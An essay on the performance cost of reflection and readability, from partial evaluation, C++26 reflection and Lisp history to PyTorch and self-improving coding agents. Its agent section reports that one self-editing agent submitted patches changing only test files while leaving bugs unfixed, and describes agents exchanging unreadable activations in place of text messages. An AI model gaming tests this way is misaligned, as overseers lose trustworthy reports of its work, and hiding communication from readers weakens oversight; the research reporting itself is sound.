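An interpreter evaluating `(+ (* x 2) 1)` has to recognise the addition and the multiplication, look up `x`, and so on. These decisions depend only on the text of the expression, so they are the same for every value of `x`. If the system makes them in advance, the remaining program just multiplies `x` by 2 and adds 1, as a compiler's output would. Yoshihiko Futamura described this link between interpreters and compilers in 1971. *Compiling Away the Meta-Level in Object-Oriented Concurrent Reflective Languages Using Partial Evaluation* (Masuhara, Matsuoka and colleagues, 1995) applied it to reflective languages, but its method treated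 the connection between an object and its metaobject as fixed.

Amin and Rompf (2018), in *Collapsing Towers of Interpreters*, wrote interpreters whose basic operations work in two ways. If ⟨a⟩ stands for a piece of code whose value isn't known yet, addition follows these rules:

```
plus 2 3        →  5
plus ⟨a⟩ ⟨b⟩    →  ⟨a + b⟩
```

If the interpreter receives a number for `x`, it computes a number. If it receives ⟨x⟩ and treats the constants as code too, it produces ⟨x * 2 + 1⟩, so the same program acts as a compiler.

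In a tower of interpreters, Amin and Rompf let only the interpreter closest to the user's program generate code. The interpreters underneath run normally during compilation and pass its code-generating operations down to the base language. However many there are, they finish their work before the compiled program starts. One could instead turn each interpreter into a compiler separately, but the program would then have to pass through all of them in turn.

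They tested this with two languages. Pink has a finite tower, while Purple has a conceptually infinite one in which a program can change every part of the interpreter. They compared these with Black, an earlier reflective language with an infinite tower, including a version that Asai (2014), in *Compiling a reflective language using MetaOCaml*, had built with a compiler. Amin and Rompf measured the time to compute the factorial of 9, repeated 100,000 times:

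| System | Interpreted | Compiled | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink | 11.5 s | 0.74 s | 15.5× |
| Purple | 2,423 s | 10.4 s | 234× |
| Black, Asai's version | 121 s | 29.7 s | 4.1× |
| Black, original version | 13.7 s | not possible | – |

Purple's speed-up is so large partly because its interpreter is so slow. The original Black, with no compiler, took only about a third longer than compiled Purple. The speed-ups were generally lower for smaller factorials, starting at 27 times for Purple and 1.2 times for Asai's Black. Factorial is also a tiny test, and larger programs could behave differently.

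More importantly, Purple can compile a program after the user has changed the interpreter, whereas Asai's version could compile only under the language's standard rules. Amin and Rompf changed the interpreter so that it also kept a count as it ran, then compiled the factorial function under the new rules. The time fell from 2,486 seconds to 19.9. The compiled function still did the extra counting, so it took about twice as long as the version without it.

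Compiling a function also fixes the rules it follows. Purple programmers compile a function by writing `clambda` instead of `lambda`, and the system then treats the function as a black box. If the program later changes the interpreter, the change doesn't affect the function until the program compiles it again.

### Moving reflection to compile time

If a program never needs to inspect or change itself while running, the compiler can do all the reflective work beforehand. C++, which users often choose for speed, has now adopted this approach. Sutter (2026) reports in *C++26 is done!* that the standards committee finished its technical work on C++26 in March 2026, and calls reflection the language's biggest upgrade since templates. The GCC compiler supports it through an optional setting (*GCC 16 Release Series*, 2026).

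Lemire (2025), in *Discover C++26’s Compile-Time Reflection*, gives the example of taking a class and listing its methods. Another common use is to print the name of a value. An enumeration is a type with a fixed list of named values, such as `red`, `green` and `blue`, which the compiler normally turns into plain numbers. Programmers who wanted the names at run time had to write out a table and keep it up to date. With C++26, a single function can do this for any enumeration:

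```cpp
template <typename E>
constexpr std::string_view name_of(E value) {
    template for (constexpr auto e : std::define_static_array(
                      std::meta::enumerators_of(^^E)))
        if (value == [:e:])
            return std::meta::identifier_of(e);
    return "unknown";
}
```

The expression `^^E` produces a description of the type `E` as data, a form of reification. The loop runs inside the compiler and writes one comparison for each named value. In each comparison, `[:e:]` turns the description of that value back into ordinary code. For three colours, the loop writes three comparisons like those a programmer would write by hand.

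C++ follows what Sutter calls the zero-overhead principle, "you don't pay for what you don't use". The running program contains the comparisons and names it needs, but no general machinery for inspecting types. Reflection adds to compile time instead. Romeo (2026) measured this increase in *The hidden compile-time cost of C++26 reflection* because slow compilation interrupts programmers' work.

wrocpp's *The hidden cost of &lt;meta&gt;* summarises Romeo's results. Turning the feature on added no measurable time, and the reflection itself took about 0.07 milliseconds for each named value. But a file that uses reflection has to include a standard header called `<meta>`, which brings in many other parts of the library. Files with this header took about 181 milliseconds to process before any reflection happened, compared with about 26 for a version that used older macros and plain text strings.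 For a project with 1,000 such files, the difference adds up to about two and a half minutes of processor time per full build.

Implementers reduced overhead mostly by giving up what Smith meant by reflection. C++26 programs can examine their types and functions during compilation, but they can't use this mechanism to inspect pending work or replace a function while running. Marr and colleagues similarly note that in Open C++, a 1996 system with a compile-time metaobject protocol, metaobjects could not change once the program was running.

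### Opening up the virtual machine

A virtual machine is the software that runs a program's code, and it usually hides its own workings. *Building Efficient and Highly Run-time Adaptable Virtual Machines* (Chari, Garbervetsky and Marr, 2016) presents TruffleMate, a virtual machine that lets a running program redefine how it finds methods, starts and finishes calls, reads and writes fields, and lays out objects in memory.

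Before almost every operation, TruffleMate has to check whether the program has redefined it, either for the object involved or for the current function call. To make these checks fast, Chari and colleagues used dispatch chains and stored each object's metaobject in its layout, the description of where its fields are in memory. The virtual machine usually has to check the layout anyway, so the same comparison also checks the metaobject. Marr notes in *Metaprogramming, Metaobject Protocols, Gradual Type Checks* that such layouts can encode many other properties of a group of objects, which compilers can use to generate efficient code. If a program changes a metaobject, TruffleMate deoptimizes the affected code.

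The results show how much depends on these optimizations. Each figure is the running time relative to the same work without the reflective feature:

| Use of reflection | Without the optimizations | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Available but unused, small benchmarks | 3.4× | 0.97× |
| Available but unused, larger benchmarks | 5.3× | 1.02× |
| Machine operations redefined | 1,532× on average | no average slowdown |
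| Making a linked list read-only | 5,946× | 3.5× |
| Counting every method call | unfinished after a day | 1× to 3.4× |

With the optimizations on, unused reflection caused no measurable slowdown on average (0.99 times the baseline running time), although the worst benchmark took 1.21 times as long. A program that made the linked list read-only with ordinary proxies took 4.1 times as long as the unprotected version, so the reflective method was slightly faster as well as simpler. In the doctoral thesis *Plataformas de ejecución de software reflexivas*, Chari (2017) reports similarly good performance for unused reflection in a second virtual machine with a different kind of compiler.

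These figures describe peak performance, after the compiler has determined which assumptions hold. TruffleMate took 8.3 seconds on average to get close to its peak, compared with 3.8 seconds for the non-reflective system it was based on. The difference would barely matter for a server that runs for weeks, but a short program might finish before the optimizations have made up for the time spent on them.

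The optimizations also depend on each operation involving only a few metaobjects. When Chari and colleagues read a field from 20 objects that each had a different metaobject, it took 18.5 times as long as the normal operation, compared with 1.1 times when all 20 objects shared one. They considered the test artificial and expected few real programs to behave this way, but there were no large applications for such machines to check this against. A program that kept rewriting itself in new ways would lose the benefit of caching.

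Memory use is harder to assess. Dispatch chains and deoptimization records both take up space that a simpler system wouldn't need. Marr and colleagues argue that the limit on a chain's length bounds its memory use, but they didn't measure that use. TruffleMate also didn't give programs access to its memory manager or compiler, so its results don't show how much overhead that access would add.

Building and maintaining these systems still takes work. Before Java 18, Java had three separate mechanisms for reflective operations, and OpenJDK's developers had to update all of them whenever they added certain language features. They redesigned reflection in Java 18 mainly to reduce this work, but the new version had gaps. OpenJDK's *Performance regression in reflective invocation of native methods* records a user's complaint that reflective calls to Java's built-in `clone` method were ten times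 slower in Java 21 than in Java 11. The user's code was not at fault, and the developers had to repair the virtual machine's libraries and backport the fix to Java 21.

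## Did reflective features survive competition between languages?

Reflection has spread among programming languages, but its most powerful kinds remain rare. According to a University of Alaska Fairbanks course page, most early high-level languages had no reflection, with Lisp the major exception, and various languages have added some since the early 1980s, often in very limited forms. This broad history doesn't fit the idea that competition removes legible designs, since reflective features should then disappear wherever a faster alternative is available. Individual cases better show why language designers kept some features and dropped others.

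### From fexprs to macros

Lisp's designers replaced fexprs, which receive unevaluated expressions at run time, with macros, which rewrite code before the program runs. Steele and Gabriel's *The Evolution of Lisp* traces Lisp macros to a short 1963 memo by Timothy Hart at MIT. Hart complained that the compiler could handle only the fexprs that existed when it was written. A macro avoids this problem because the compiler can expand it into ordinary code and compile the result.

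Macros were awkward to write until the late 1970s, when a dialect called Lisp Machine Lisp introduced a standard notation for them. Here is a macro that runs a piece of code twice:

```lisp
(defmacro twice (form)
  `(progn ,form ,form))
```

The backquote marks a template, and each comma marks a place to fill in. The compiler replaces `(twice (beep))` with `(progn (beep) (beep))`, and no part of the macro remains in the running program.

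Kent Pitman's 1980 paper *Special Forms in Lisp* compared fexprs, macros and a third, related mechanism, and concluded that Lisp needed only macros. Fexprs could cause compilers and other programs to process code incorrectly, and they could evaluate an expression in the wrong context. Pitman has since described the paper as a summary of what much of the Lisp community already thought. Common Lisp, which merged several dialects in 1984, left fexprs out. It has a small, fixed set of "special forms", constructs such as `if` that don't simply evaluate all their arguments. *Common Lisp the Language, 2nd Edition* explains that a program that analyses code needs special knowledge of each special form but can expand any macro without such knowledge.

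So the designers wanted more than speed. By dropping fexprs, they made Lisp programs less legible to themselves and more legible to outside readers.

Macros also created a conflict between speed and legibility. Interpreters for MacLisp, an older dialect, expanded a macro call every time they reached it, so programmers started overwriting each call with its expansion. The program ran faster, but anyone who printed the function saw the expansion instead of the original code. Around 1978, Lisp Machine Lisp began storing both versions together, running the expansion and printing the original.

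Fexprs did survive in R, though, a language popular with statisticians. An R function can retrieve the expression that its caller wrote as an argument. The command `plot(height, weight)` uses this to label the axes "height" and "weight". R is slow too, but its users run most heavy calculations in compiled routines, and the feature saves them typing every day.

### Lisp machines

Lisp machines were computers built to run Lisp well. Richard Greenblatt started MIT's Lisp machine project in 1974 and aimed to build each machine for less than $70,000. On an ordinary computer, a Lisp program has to check that two values are numbers before it adds them. A Lisp machine could do the check and the addition at the same time. It also had hardware support for function calls and for reclaiming unused memory. Its system software was written mostly in Lisp, and a programmer could pause a running program,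 change it and resume it.

Two companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Incorporated, began selling these computers in the early 1980s, but by the end of the decade the business was failing. Dan Weinreb, a co-founder of Symbolics, gives several reasons in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI* and the posts archived with it. Sun and Apollo began selling general-purpose workstations that used cheap, rapidly improving processors from larger companies. With new compilers, these workstations ran Lisp well enough for most purposes. Their owners could also use a growing stock of Unix software that Symbolics machines couldn't run. Symbolics needed other companies to write applications for its machines, but only one, the design-software firm ICAD, ever sold a product that ran solely on them.

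Symbolics had other problems. Much of its business depended on expert systems, which were AI programs built from hand-written rules, and demand for them collapsed around 1988 after years of hype. The US defence research agency DARPA, which had funded many Symbolics customers, cut its spending. Symbolics had also taken long leases on offices and a factory that it turned out not to need.

By then, Lisp had almost no speed disadvantage when experts wrote it. Gabriel (1991), in *Lisp*, reports three small benchmarks from 1987 in which Lisp programs on a Sun workstation took 0.90, 0.98 and 1.07 times as long as C programs. Gabriel worked for Lucid, which sold Lisp compilers. The same article shows how easily competent programmers could write slow Lisp. In one application, they had described three arrays too loosely for the compiler to optimize access to them, and correcting the descriptions made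 the whole system 20% faster. C compilers required such details from the start, so the speed lost to Lisp's legibility depended partly on the programmer.

Yet Gabriel also reports that many people thought Lisp was doing poorly as a business. His explanation, "worse is better", was that software with a simple implementation can beat software with a better design. C and the Unix operating system gave people perhaps 50–80% of what they wanted, but programmers could easily move them to small, cheap machines. People got used to them, and then pressure came to improve them.

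Gabriel illustrates the difference with an interruption during a long system operation. MIT's approach backed out and restored the user's program to a state from which it could restart the operation. Unix sometimes returned an error code and left the program to retry. This made the operating system simpler but gave every application programmer another case to handle.

Cheap workstations explain why specialised hardware lost, but Common Lisp also ran on those workstations, so many of Lisp's reflective features survived. "Worse is better" helps to explain why C and Unix spread so much further than Lisp. Both explanations can be true even if customers never rejected legibility. In fact, a simple implementation is easier for its developers to read, and the MIT programmer in Gabriel's story had been reading the Unix source code. The failure of Lisp machines is better evidence against selling a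 computer that needs its own processors and software than against making programs inspectable.

### Phone apps and cloud services

Reflection can make a program larger even if the program rarely uses it. Compilers for phone apps usually leave out code that the app never needs, a technique called tree shaking. If an app imports 100 classes and its source shows that it uses only two, the compiler can discard the other 98. But if the app can read a class's name from a database and create an object of that class, the compiler can't determine which classes the app will need. It has to keep all of them, along with any code they might call.

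Google's Dart language has a library for this kind of reflection, `dart:mirrors`, but Flutter, a framework many developers use to build Dart apps, doesn't allow it. In December 2020, Thomsen told users in *Request for feedback* (2020) that the Dart team was considering discontinuing the library. In the accompanying GitHub issue, mit-mit (2020) wrote that Flutter had disabled mirrors for years. mit-mit gave tree shaking, the removal of unused code, as a reason, since reflection "essentially makes all code implicitly used", and added that the library had fallen well behind the rest of the language.

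Many users wanted reflection. In 2017, a developer in the discussion *Dart:mirror in flutter* had asked how else to save objects to a database and restore them. Daniel Varga, replying to Thomsen, ran a web server that depended on mirrors and preferred some slowness at run time to waiting minutes for a code generator. Guyren Howe thought developers should decide for themselves whether to accept larger programs. Jonathan Rezende objected that one developer's decision affects others, because importing a package that used mirrors could enlarge an app.

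The main substitute is Reflectable, a package that generates descriptions of selected classes when the developer builds the program. Erik Ernst, a Google engineer, explained in the same discussion that it can't do everything mirrors can. For example, if a variable can hold any list of widgets, generated code can't detect that its current list was created specifically for `SpecialWidget` objects. The full mirrors library still exists outside Flutter, but Dart's source code marks it as unstable and supported only by the Dart virtual machine.

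*Linguistic Reflection in Java*, by Kirby, Morrison and Stemple, uses reflection to combine database tables that share columns. The correct code depends on the tables' columns and data types, which the programmer may not know in advance. The running program therefore inspects the tables, then writes, compiles and loads a suitable function. This saves programmers from writing a separate function for every pair of table types.

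GraalVM Native Image, an Oracle tool that turns Java programs into standalone executables, restricts reflection. The build must include all the code the program can run, a requirement known as the closed-world assumption. Starting from the program's entry point, Native Image finds the code the program can reach and discards the rest. It can usually handle a reflective call that names a class directly in the source, but if the name comes from a file or a user, the developer has to declare the class in advance. A recording tool can list such classes during test runs, but it misses any that the tests don't use. By default, a program also can't load a class that it generates while running.

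Wimmer, Stancu and colleagues (2019) explain the reasons for this design in *Initialize Once, Start Fast*. Cloud services often start many small programs, so slow starts and high memory use increase hosting bills. Native Image started programs up to about 100 times faster than HotSpot, the standard Java virtual machine. Developers who need unrestricted reflection can still use HotSpot.

### Python in machine learning

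Python is easy to inspect but very slow at arithmetic. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) compares programs that multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. Plain Python took about seven hours. A straightforward C version was 47 times faster than Python, and a highly optimized one was more than 60,000 times faster, finishing in 0.41 seconds.

Python nevertheless became the main language of machine learning, because Python programs usually pass the arithmetic to compiled routines called kernels. If Python spends 10 microseconds preparing a matrix multiplication and a kernel takes 0.41 seconds to perform it, Python adds only about 0.002% to the running time.

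On a graphics processor (GPU), even that share can disappear. Paszke, Gross and colleagues (2019) explain this in *PyTorch*, a paper on the machine-learning library Facebook released under that name in 2017. Python runs on the main processor and queues kernels, the small programs that the GPU runs. In one image-recognition model, the GPU took about three times as long to run the kernels as Python took to queue them, so the GPU always had work waiting. With very small kernels, the GPU might empty the queue and have to wait for Python.

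Python's inspectability was only one of its attractions. It was also free and easy to learn, and it already had good scientific libraries. PyTorch's predecessor, Torch, used Lua, and PyTorch gained access to these libraries by moving to Python.

### PyTorch and TensorFlow

PyTorch's main competitor was TensorFlow, which Google released in 2015. In early versions of TensorFlow, a Python program first built a static graph, a description of all the operations in a model, and then asked a separate system to run it. With the whole graph available in advance, the system could optimize it and run it without Python. PyTorch performed each operation as soon as Python reached it, which is called eager execution. The difference appears in two lines:

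```python
h = x @ w     # multiply two matrices
print(h)
```

Printing `h` in PyTorch shows its numbers, but in early TensorFlow it showed a description of a step in the graph, because TensorFlow hadn't calculated any numbers yet. PyTorch's eager execution makes it easier for a researcher to find out why a model is misbehaving, though a compiler can analyse a static graph more easily.

Paszke and colleagues, who developed PyTorch, considered a 10% slowdown acceptable for a much simpler library, but not a 100% slowdown. In six benchmarks, PyTorch came within 17% of the fastest framework, mainly because the frameworks called the same kernels. The team also listed "worse is better" among its principles, since keeping the internals simple left more time to add features.

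Researchers switched quickly from TensorFlow to PyTorch. In *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019*, Horace He (2019) counted papers at major conferences that used either framework. PyTorch's share was 69% at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, and above 75% at two language-processing conferences. He mentions that researchers could pause a PyTorch model anywhere with Python's ordinary debugger. TensorFlow remained stronger in industry, where some companies found Python's overhead too high for their servers or needed to run models on phones. But later in 2019, TensorFlow 2.0 also made eager execution the default.

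PyTorch 2 then added an optional compiler, which programmers turn on with `torch.compile`. Ansel, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe it in *PyTorch 2*, a paper presented at the ASPLOS conference. It works as follows:

1. Just before a Python function runs, a component called TorchDynamo reads the function's bytecode and the values of its variables.
2. It follows the bytecode and collects the PyTorch operations into a graph.
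3. Another component, TorchInductor, turns the graph into fast kernels, merging operations where possible.
4. TorchDynamo writes new bytecode that calls these kernels. It adds guards for assumptions such as the sizes of the arrays, and the system recompiles the function if one fails.

When TorchDynamo reaches code it can't add to the graph, it usually ends the graph, lets Python run that code normally, and then starts another graph. The programmer doesn't have to rewrite the model as a static graph. The method depends on reflection, since TorchDynamo needs access to Python's bytecode and frames to build the graph.

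The compiler made trained models run 2.27 times faster on average than eager execution, and made training 1.41 times faster, across more than 180 models on an Nvidia A100 GPU. The biggest gains came from merging kernels, which avoids repeatedly moving intermediate results in and out of memory. Merged kernels don't keep those results as separate arrays, so a researcher who wants to inspect them has to run the model without the compiler or change the code.

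These speed-ups also show that a legibility tax can rise while the legible design stays the same. In 2019, eager PyTorch was within 17% of the fastest framework tested. Compared with the compiler in PyTorch 2, eager execution took 2.27 times as long to run a model and 1.41 times as long to train one. The hardware and models differed, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 2019 result, but better compilers clearly made eager execution relatively slower. PyTorch's developers responded by adding a compiler and keeping eager execution as the default.

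### Conditions for survival

The people who bear the cost of reflection are often not the people who use it:

| Feature | Main cost | Who bears it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fexprs in Lisp | Missed optimizations | Users of any compiled program | Dropped from Common Lisp |
| Lisp machines | Expensive hardware, little outside software | The buyer | Replaced by Lisp on ordinary computers |
| Dart mirrors | Larger apps | People who download them | Disabled in Flutter, kept elsewhere |
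| Java reflection in Native Image | Larger programs, slower starts | Whoever pays for hosting | Restricted to declared uses |
| Python | Slow interpreter | Mostly programmers who chose Python | Kept |
| Eager PyTorch | Missed optimizations | Researchers and their employers | Kept, with an optional compiler |

Python and PyTorch programmers accept slower code in return for easier debugging. If Flutter supported mirrors, developers would get the convenience, but their users would have to download larger apps. Lisp machines are an exception because they failed even though their buyers were the ones who benefited. They failed once buyers could get most of the same benefits for less money.

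It also helps if the readable code doesn't do most of the computation. Python can be thousands of times slower than optimized code and still add little to a large model's running time. But this doesn't help when the overhead comes from keeping code available for inspection. Mirrors might run for only a few milliseconds in an app and still prevent the compiler from removing most of its unused code.

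Demand from programmers is a weaker guide to which features survive. Programmers wanted Dart's mirrors and Java's reflection as well as Python's debugger, and Symbolics had enthusiastic customers. Demand probably matters more when the people who want a feature can also choose the language, as researchers often can.

Six well-known cases can't establish a general rule, particularly since their outcomes were known before anyone looked for conditions that might explain them. Three yes-or-no conditions allow eight combinations, so it's easy to find some rule that fits six cases. Other causes might also explain the outcomes. Google and Facebook had the money to support their frameworks, and Symbolics might have lasted longer with better managers. Few people write histories of languages that failed early, whether reflective or not. A fairer test would take every language released in some period,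 record each one's reflective features at the start, and track how many people used it.

Dart and Java allow a more controlled comparison because each language can be studied in different settings. In both, developers kept full reflection on an ordinary virtual machine and restricted it where program size or startup time mattered more. This supports the idea that the setting affects which features survive, though Dart's reflection library, mirrors, remained unstable even on the virtual machine, and the Dart team also had other work to do.

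## What do AI agents gain and lose by working through readable code and instructions?

A reflective language lets a program inspect and change itself, but a programmer usually decides in advance what the program will look for and change. AI researchers have long wanted programs that make these decisions themselves. Such a program needs a way to tell which changes to its own code are likely to help.

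### AM and Eurisko

In 1976, Douglas Lenat presented AM, a program that searched for interesting mathematical concepts. AM stored each concept as a short piece of Lisp. It made new concepts by changing old ones, guided by a large collection of rules of thumb called heuristics. For example, this function tests whether two lists are equal:

```lisp
(defun same (x y)
  (if (or (atom x) (atom y))
      (eq x y)
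      (and
        (same (car x) (car y))      ; compare the first items
        (same (cdr x) (cdr y)))))   ; compare the rest
```

Without the line that compares the first items, the function tests only whether the lists have the same length. AM reached the idea of number through a similar change.

Haase recalls in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM seemed to bring super-intelligent machines close, but that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared". In *EURISKO*, Lenat attributes this to AM's inability to discover new heuristics, or rules of thumb. AM needed heuristics suited to each new area of mathematics it entered, but it had only the ones it started with.

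Lenat's next program, Eurisko, therefore treated heuristics as another kind of concept to modify. This proved much harder than expected, and Lenat and Brown explain why in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. Lisp suits mathematics so well that a small edit to the definition of a mathematical concept often produces another sensible concept. But Lenat had written the heuristics as large blocks of Lisp code, and small edits to those almost always produced useless rules. He then designed a language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots, including ones for its conditions and actions, so that small edits usually made sense.

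Both versions of the heuristics were readable text. The second worked better because its parts matched the parts of the idea, so changing one part changed only one thing. At the other extreme, changing a single weight in a neural network rarely has an effect anyone could name.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a stricter way to choose edits. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher, which looks for a replacement program together with a proof of this statement:

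```
utility of switching now  >  utility of keeping the current code
```

Utility here usually means the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. Keeping the current code includes continuing to search, so the utility of keeping it already counts any better rewrite the machine might find later. If waiting were better, the claim that rewriting now has higher utility would be false, and the machine couldn't prove it. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine accepts is globally optimal, given its utility function and a consistent set of axioms.

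Those axioms have to describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, the costs and rewards of its actions, and the ways its environment might respond. This is an unusually demanding version of Smith's requirement that a reflective system have an explicit account of itself. The machine can also turn the current contents of its memory into a theorem, which is a form of reification. It can't do this with some values, such as the record of which instruction comes next, because they change while the machine is reading them.

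Searching for proofs takes the most computation. Generating every possible proof in order of size takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the proof. Schmidhuber's searcher instead runs programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. With K possible instructions, a program of n instructions gets about 1/Kⁿ of the time. Suppose K is 10 and the right program needs 1,000 steps to write its proof. If that program has 12 instructions, the search could take around 10¹⁵ steps, or 12 days at a billion steps per second. If it has 20, the search could take three million years. The searcher is "optimal" only in the sense that the slowdown factor, Kⁿ, doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem.

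Some rewrites might have short proofs, such as doubling the speed of a subroutine that the machine will use for as long as it runs. But Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements have no proof, so the machine has to reject some rewrites that would help. For an agent built on a language model, even simple changes are too hard to prove useful. To prove that a new search tool would help, the machine would need a precise theory of how the model would use it. Schmidhuber's later overview, *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, says that practical Gödel machines did not yet exist.

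### Agents that edit their own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Their system starts with a simple coding agent, whose Python wrapper lets the model run commands and edit files. It then repeats this loop:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours versions that score well and have few children.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes an improvement.
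3. The parent adds the improvement to a copy of its own Python code.
4. The system tries the new version on 10 programming tasks. If the version can still edit code, it gets another 50, and the most promising versions get 140 more.
5. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. In a separate run on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

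The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. A single 60-task test costs about $350, so testing probably accounts for most of the total. Zhang and colleagues also tried having the original agent make all the edits, so that improvements to the agent didn't improve the editing. That run cost about $10,000, but the gains tapered off early.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent could rewrite its tools, its prompts and the order in which it worked, but not the model's weights, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that Gödel Agent uses monkey patching, which replaces a program's functions while it runs. This is closer to 3-Lisp than the Darwin Gödel Machine's method,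 which is to edit a copy and start it afresh.

Later systems use more of the information in the archive. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent compare its attempts at two different tasks, or its attempt at one task with another agent's. If an agent fails two tasks in the same way, the fault is more likely to be in its code than in either task. With a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the system improved from 68.3% to 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and from 50.8% to 93.2% on 60 Polyglot tasks. The runs took 96 and 40 hours on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs.

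These experiments show that an agent can improve a great deal through edits to its readable wrapper while its unreadable weights stay fixed. None of them compares editing the wrapper with spending the same money on training the weights, so they don't measure how much efficiency, if any, an agent loses by relying on readable parts.

### Choosing edits by reading them

Testing every new version is expensive. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system designed to avoid this testing. The agent proposes seven improvements and adds each to a separate copy of its code. It then reads all the working copies, decides which changes complement, duplicate or conflict with each other, and writes one new version that combines the best changes. Simple automatic checks confirm that the new version runs, but the agent never sees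 a test score.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which picks parents by how well their descendants perform. All three used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and could edit the same starting agent. The scores below are averages over three runs:

| | Starting agent | Darwin | Huxley | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 60.0% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
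| SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| Polyglot | 64.0% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% |
| Cost of a run | – | $45 | $30 | $8 |
| Time | – | 43.2 h | 15.7 h | 4.9 h |

The Darwin and Huxley machines chose their edits by testing on the same 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks that supply the top row, which probably flatters them. Even so, they lead ELITE there by less than two tasks. On the other two benchmarks, which none of the systems used while editing, ELITE did better, and the agents that had relied on test scores barely improved. (The Darwin Gödel Machine's own cost was about 500 times lower here than in the original experiment, largely because the model was so much cheaper.)

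This is a direct benefit of self-legibility, because an agent can decide by reading its changes only if it can understand them. The agent's judgment is still fallible. When Ren and colleagues later tested seven edited copies from one round, six scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, while the seventh scored 3.3%. The combined version scored 81.7%, so the agent had avoided the failure but missed the best option. Two of the five updates in that run made the agent worse. When the experimenters removed the automatic checks, the average score across the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%.

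### Instructions in ordinary language

Ordinary prose organises much of an agent's work. Prompts contain the model's instructions, memory files hold notes from earlier sessions, and skill files describe how to do particular kinds of job. Agents in teams also send each other messages. Together these texts form a natural-language scaffold that anyone who can read the language can inspect and edit.

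One of the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits to itself shows how this differs from code. The agent sometimes submitted a patch (a set of proposed code changes) that altered only test files and left the bug in place. It added a Python check that rejects such patches and starts another attempt. In simplified form, the check recognises test files like this:

```python
def is_test(path):
    return (path.startswith(("tests/", "test_"))
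            or path.endswith("_test.py"))
```

It also added a note in English to the prompt for the next attempt, asking the model to change the main source files too.

The Python check always rejects a patch when its condition is met. The note only makes some responses more likely, and the model may not follow it. In Smith's terms, the note has a weaker causal connection to the agent's behaviour. But the note covers cases that the check misses. A patch that changes only `mylib/tests/test_io.py` passes the check because the path starts with `mylib`. A programmer can find that mistake by reading the function and fix it quickly.

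Instructions also use computing power every time the model reads them. If an agent makes 50 calls to a model and includes a 2,000-token skill file in each, the model processes 100,000 tokens of instructions, although saving the results of earlier processing reduces the computation needed for repeats. A developer could instead train the behaviour into the model's weights so that it no longer has to read the instructions. But changing the behaviour would then require more training, and nobody could check the rule by opening a file.

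### Replacing messages with activations

When agents communicate in text, each has to write its message one token at a time, and the next agent has to process it. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tests a method called LatentMAS that removes most of this text.

In one set-up, four copies of a model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver. In the text version, each copy writes out its reasoning for the next. In LatentMAS, only the solver writes text. Each of the other three takes the activations from its last layer, adjusts them to resemble an ordinary input, and feeds them back in instead of choosing a token. It repeats this for up to 80 steps, then passes on its key-value cache, the numbers a transformer stores at each layer so that it doesn't have to process earlier tokens again. The method needs no extra training.

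These are some of the results for Qwen3-8B, with accuracy, output tokens and seconds per run:

| Benchmark | One model, text | Four agents, text | Four agents, LatentMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 81.1%, 1,280, 449 s | 92.3%, 2,324, 1,739 s | 93.8%, 860, 543 s |
| MedQA (medicine) | 53.0%, 2,098, 476 s | 75.0%, 4,260, 1,923 s | 75.3%, 1,555, 928 s |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 74.4%, 2,507, 502 s | 80.5%, 4,593, 1,619 s | 80.5%, 1,866, 497 s |
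| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 50.0%, 12,891, 421 s | 53.3%, 38,596, 2,808 s | 56.7%, 8,953, 688 s |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 39.9%, 6,435, 813 s | 43.4%, 17,986, 5,771 s | 45.5%, 4,571, 854 s |

Accuracy is nearly the same with text and with activations. The gap on AIME 2024 is one question out of 30. Time is a fairer measure of efficiency than token count, because the silent steps take time but produce no tokens. Measured in time, the legibility tax on the text team ranges from 2.1 on MedQA to 6.8 on GPQA-Diamond. Across all nine benchmarks and three model sizes, LatentMAS was about four times faster than text in this set-up and used 70.8% fewer tokens.

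Much of this overhead comes from dividing the work among four agents. A single model writing text was faster than LatentMAS on four of these five benchmarks, though less accurate on all of them. The measured savings are also far below what the theory allows. Zou and colleagues calculate that a silent step in Qwen3-8B could carry as much information as 377 tokens, because a set of activations contains thousands of numbers, while a token identifies one item from a fixed vocabulary. Either the models put far less useful information than that into each step, or the tasks don't require it.

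### When text is worth the extra computing

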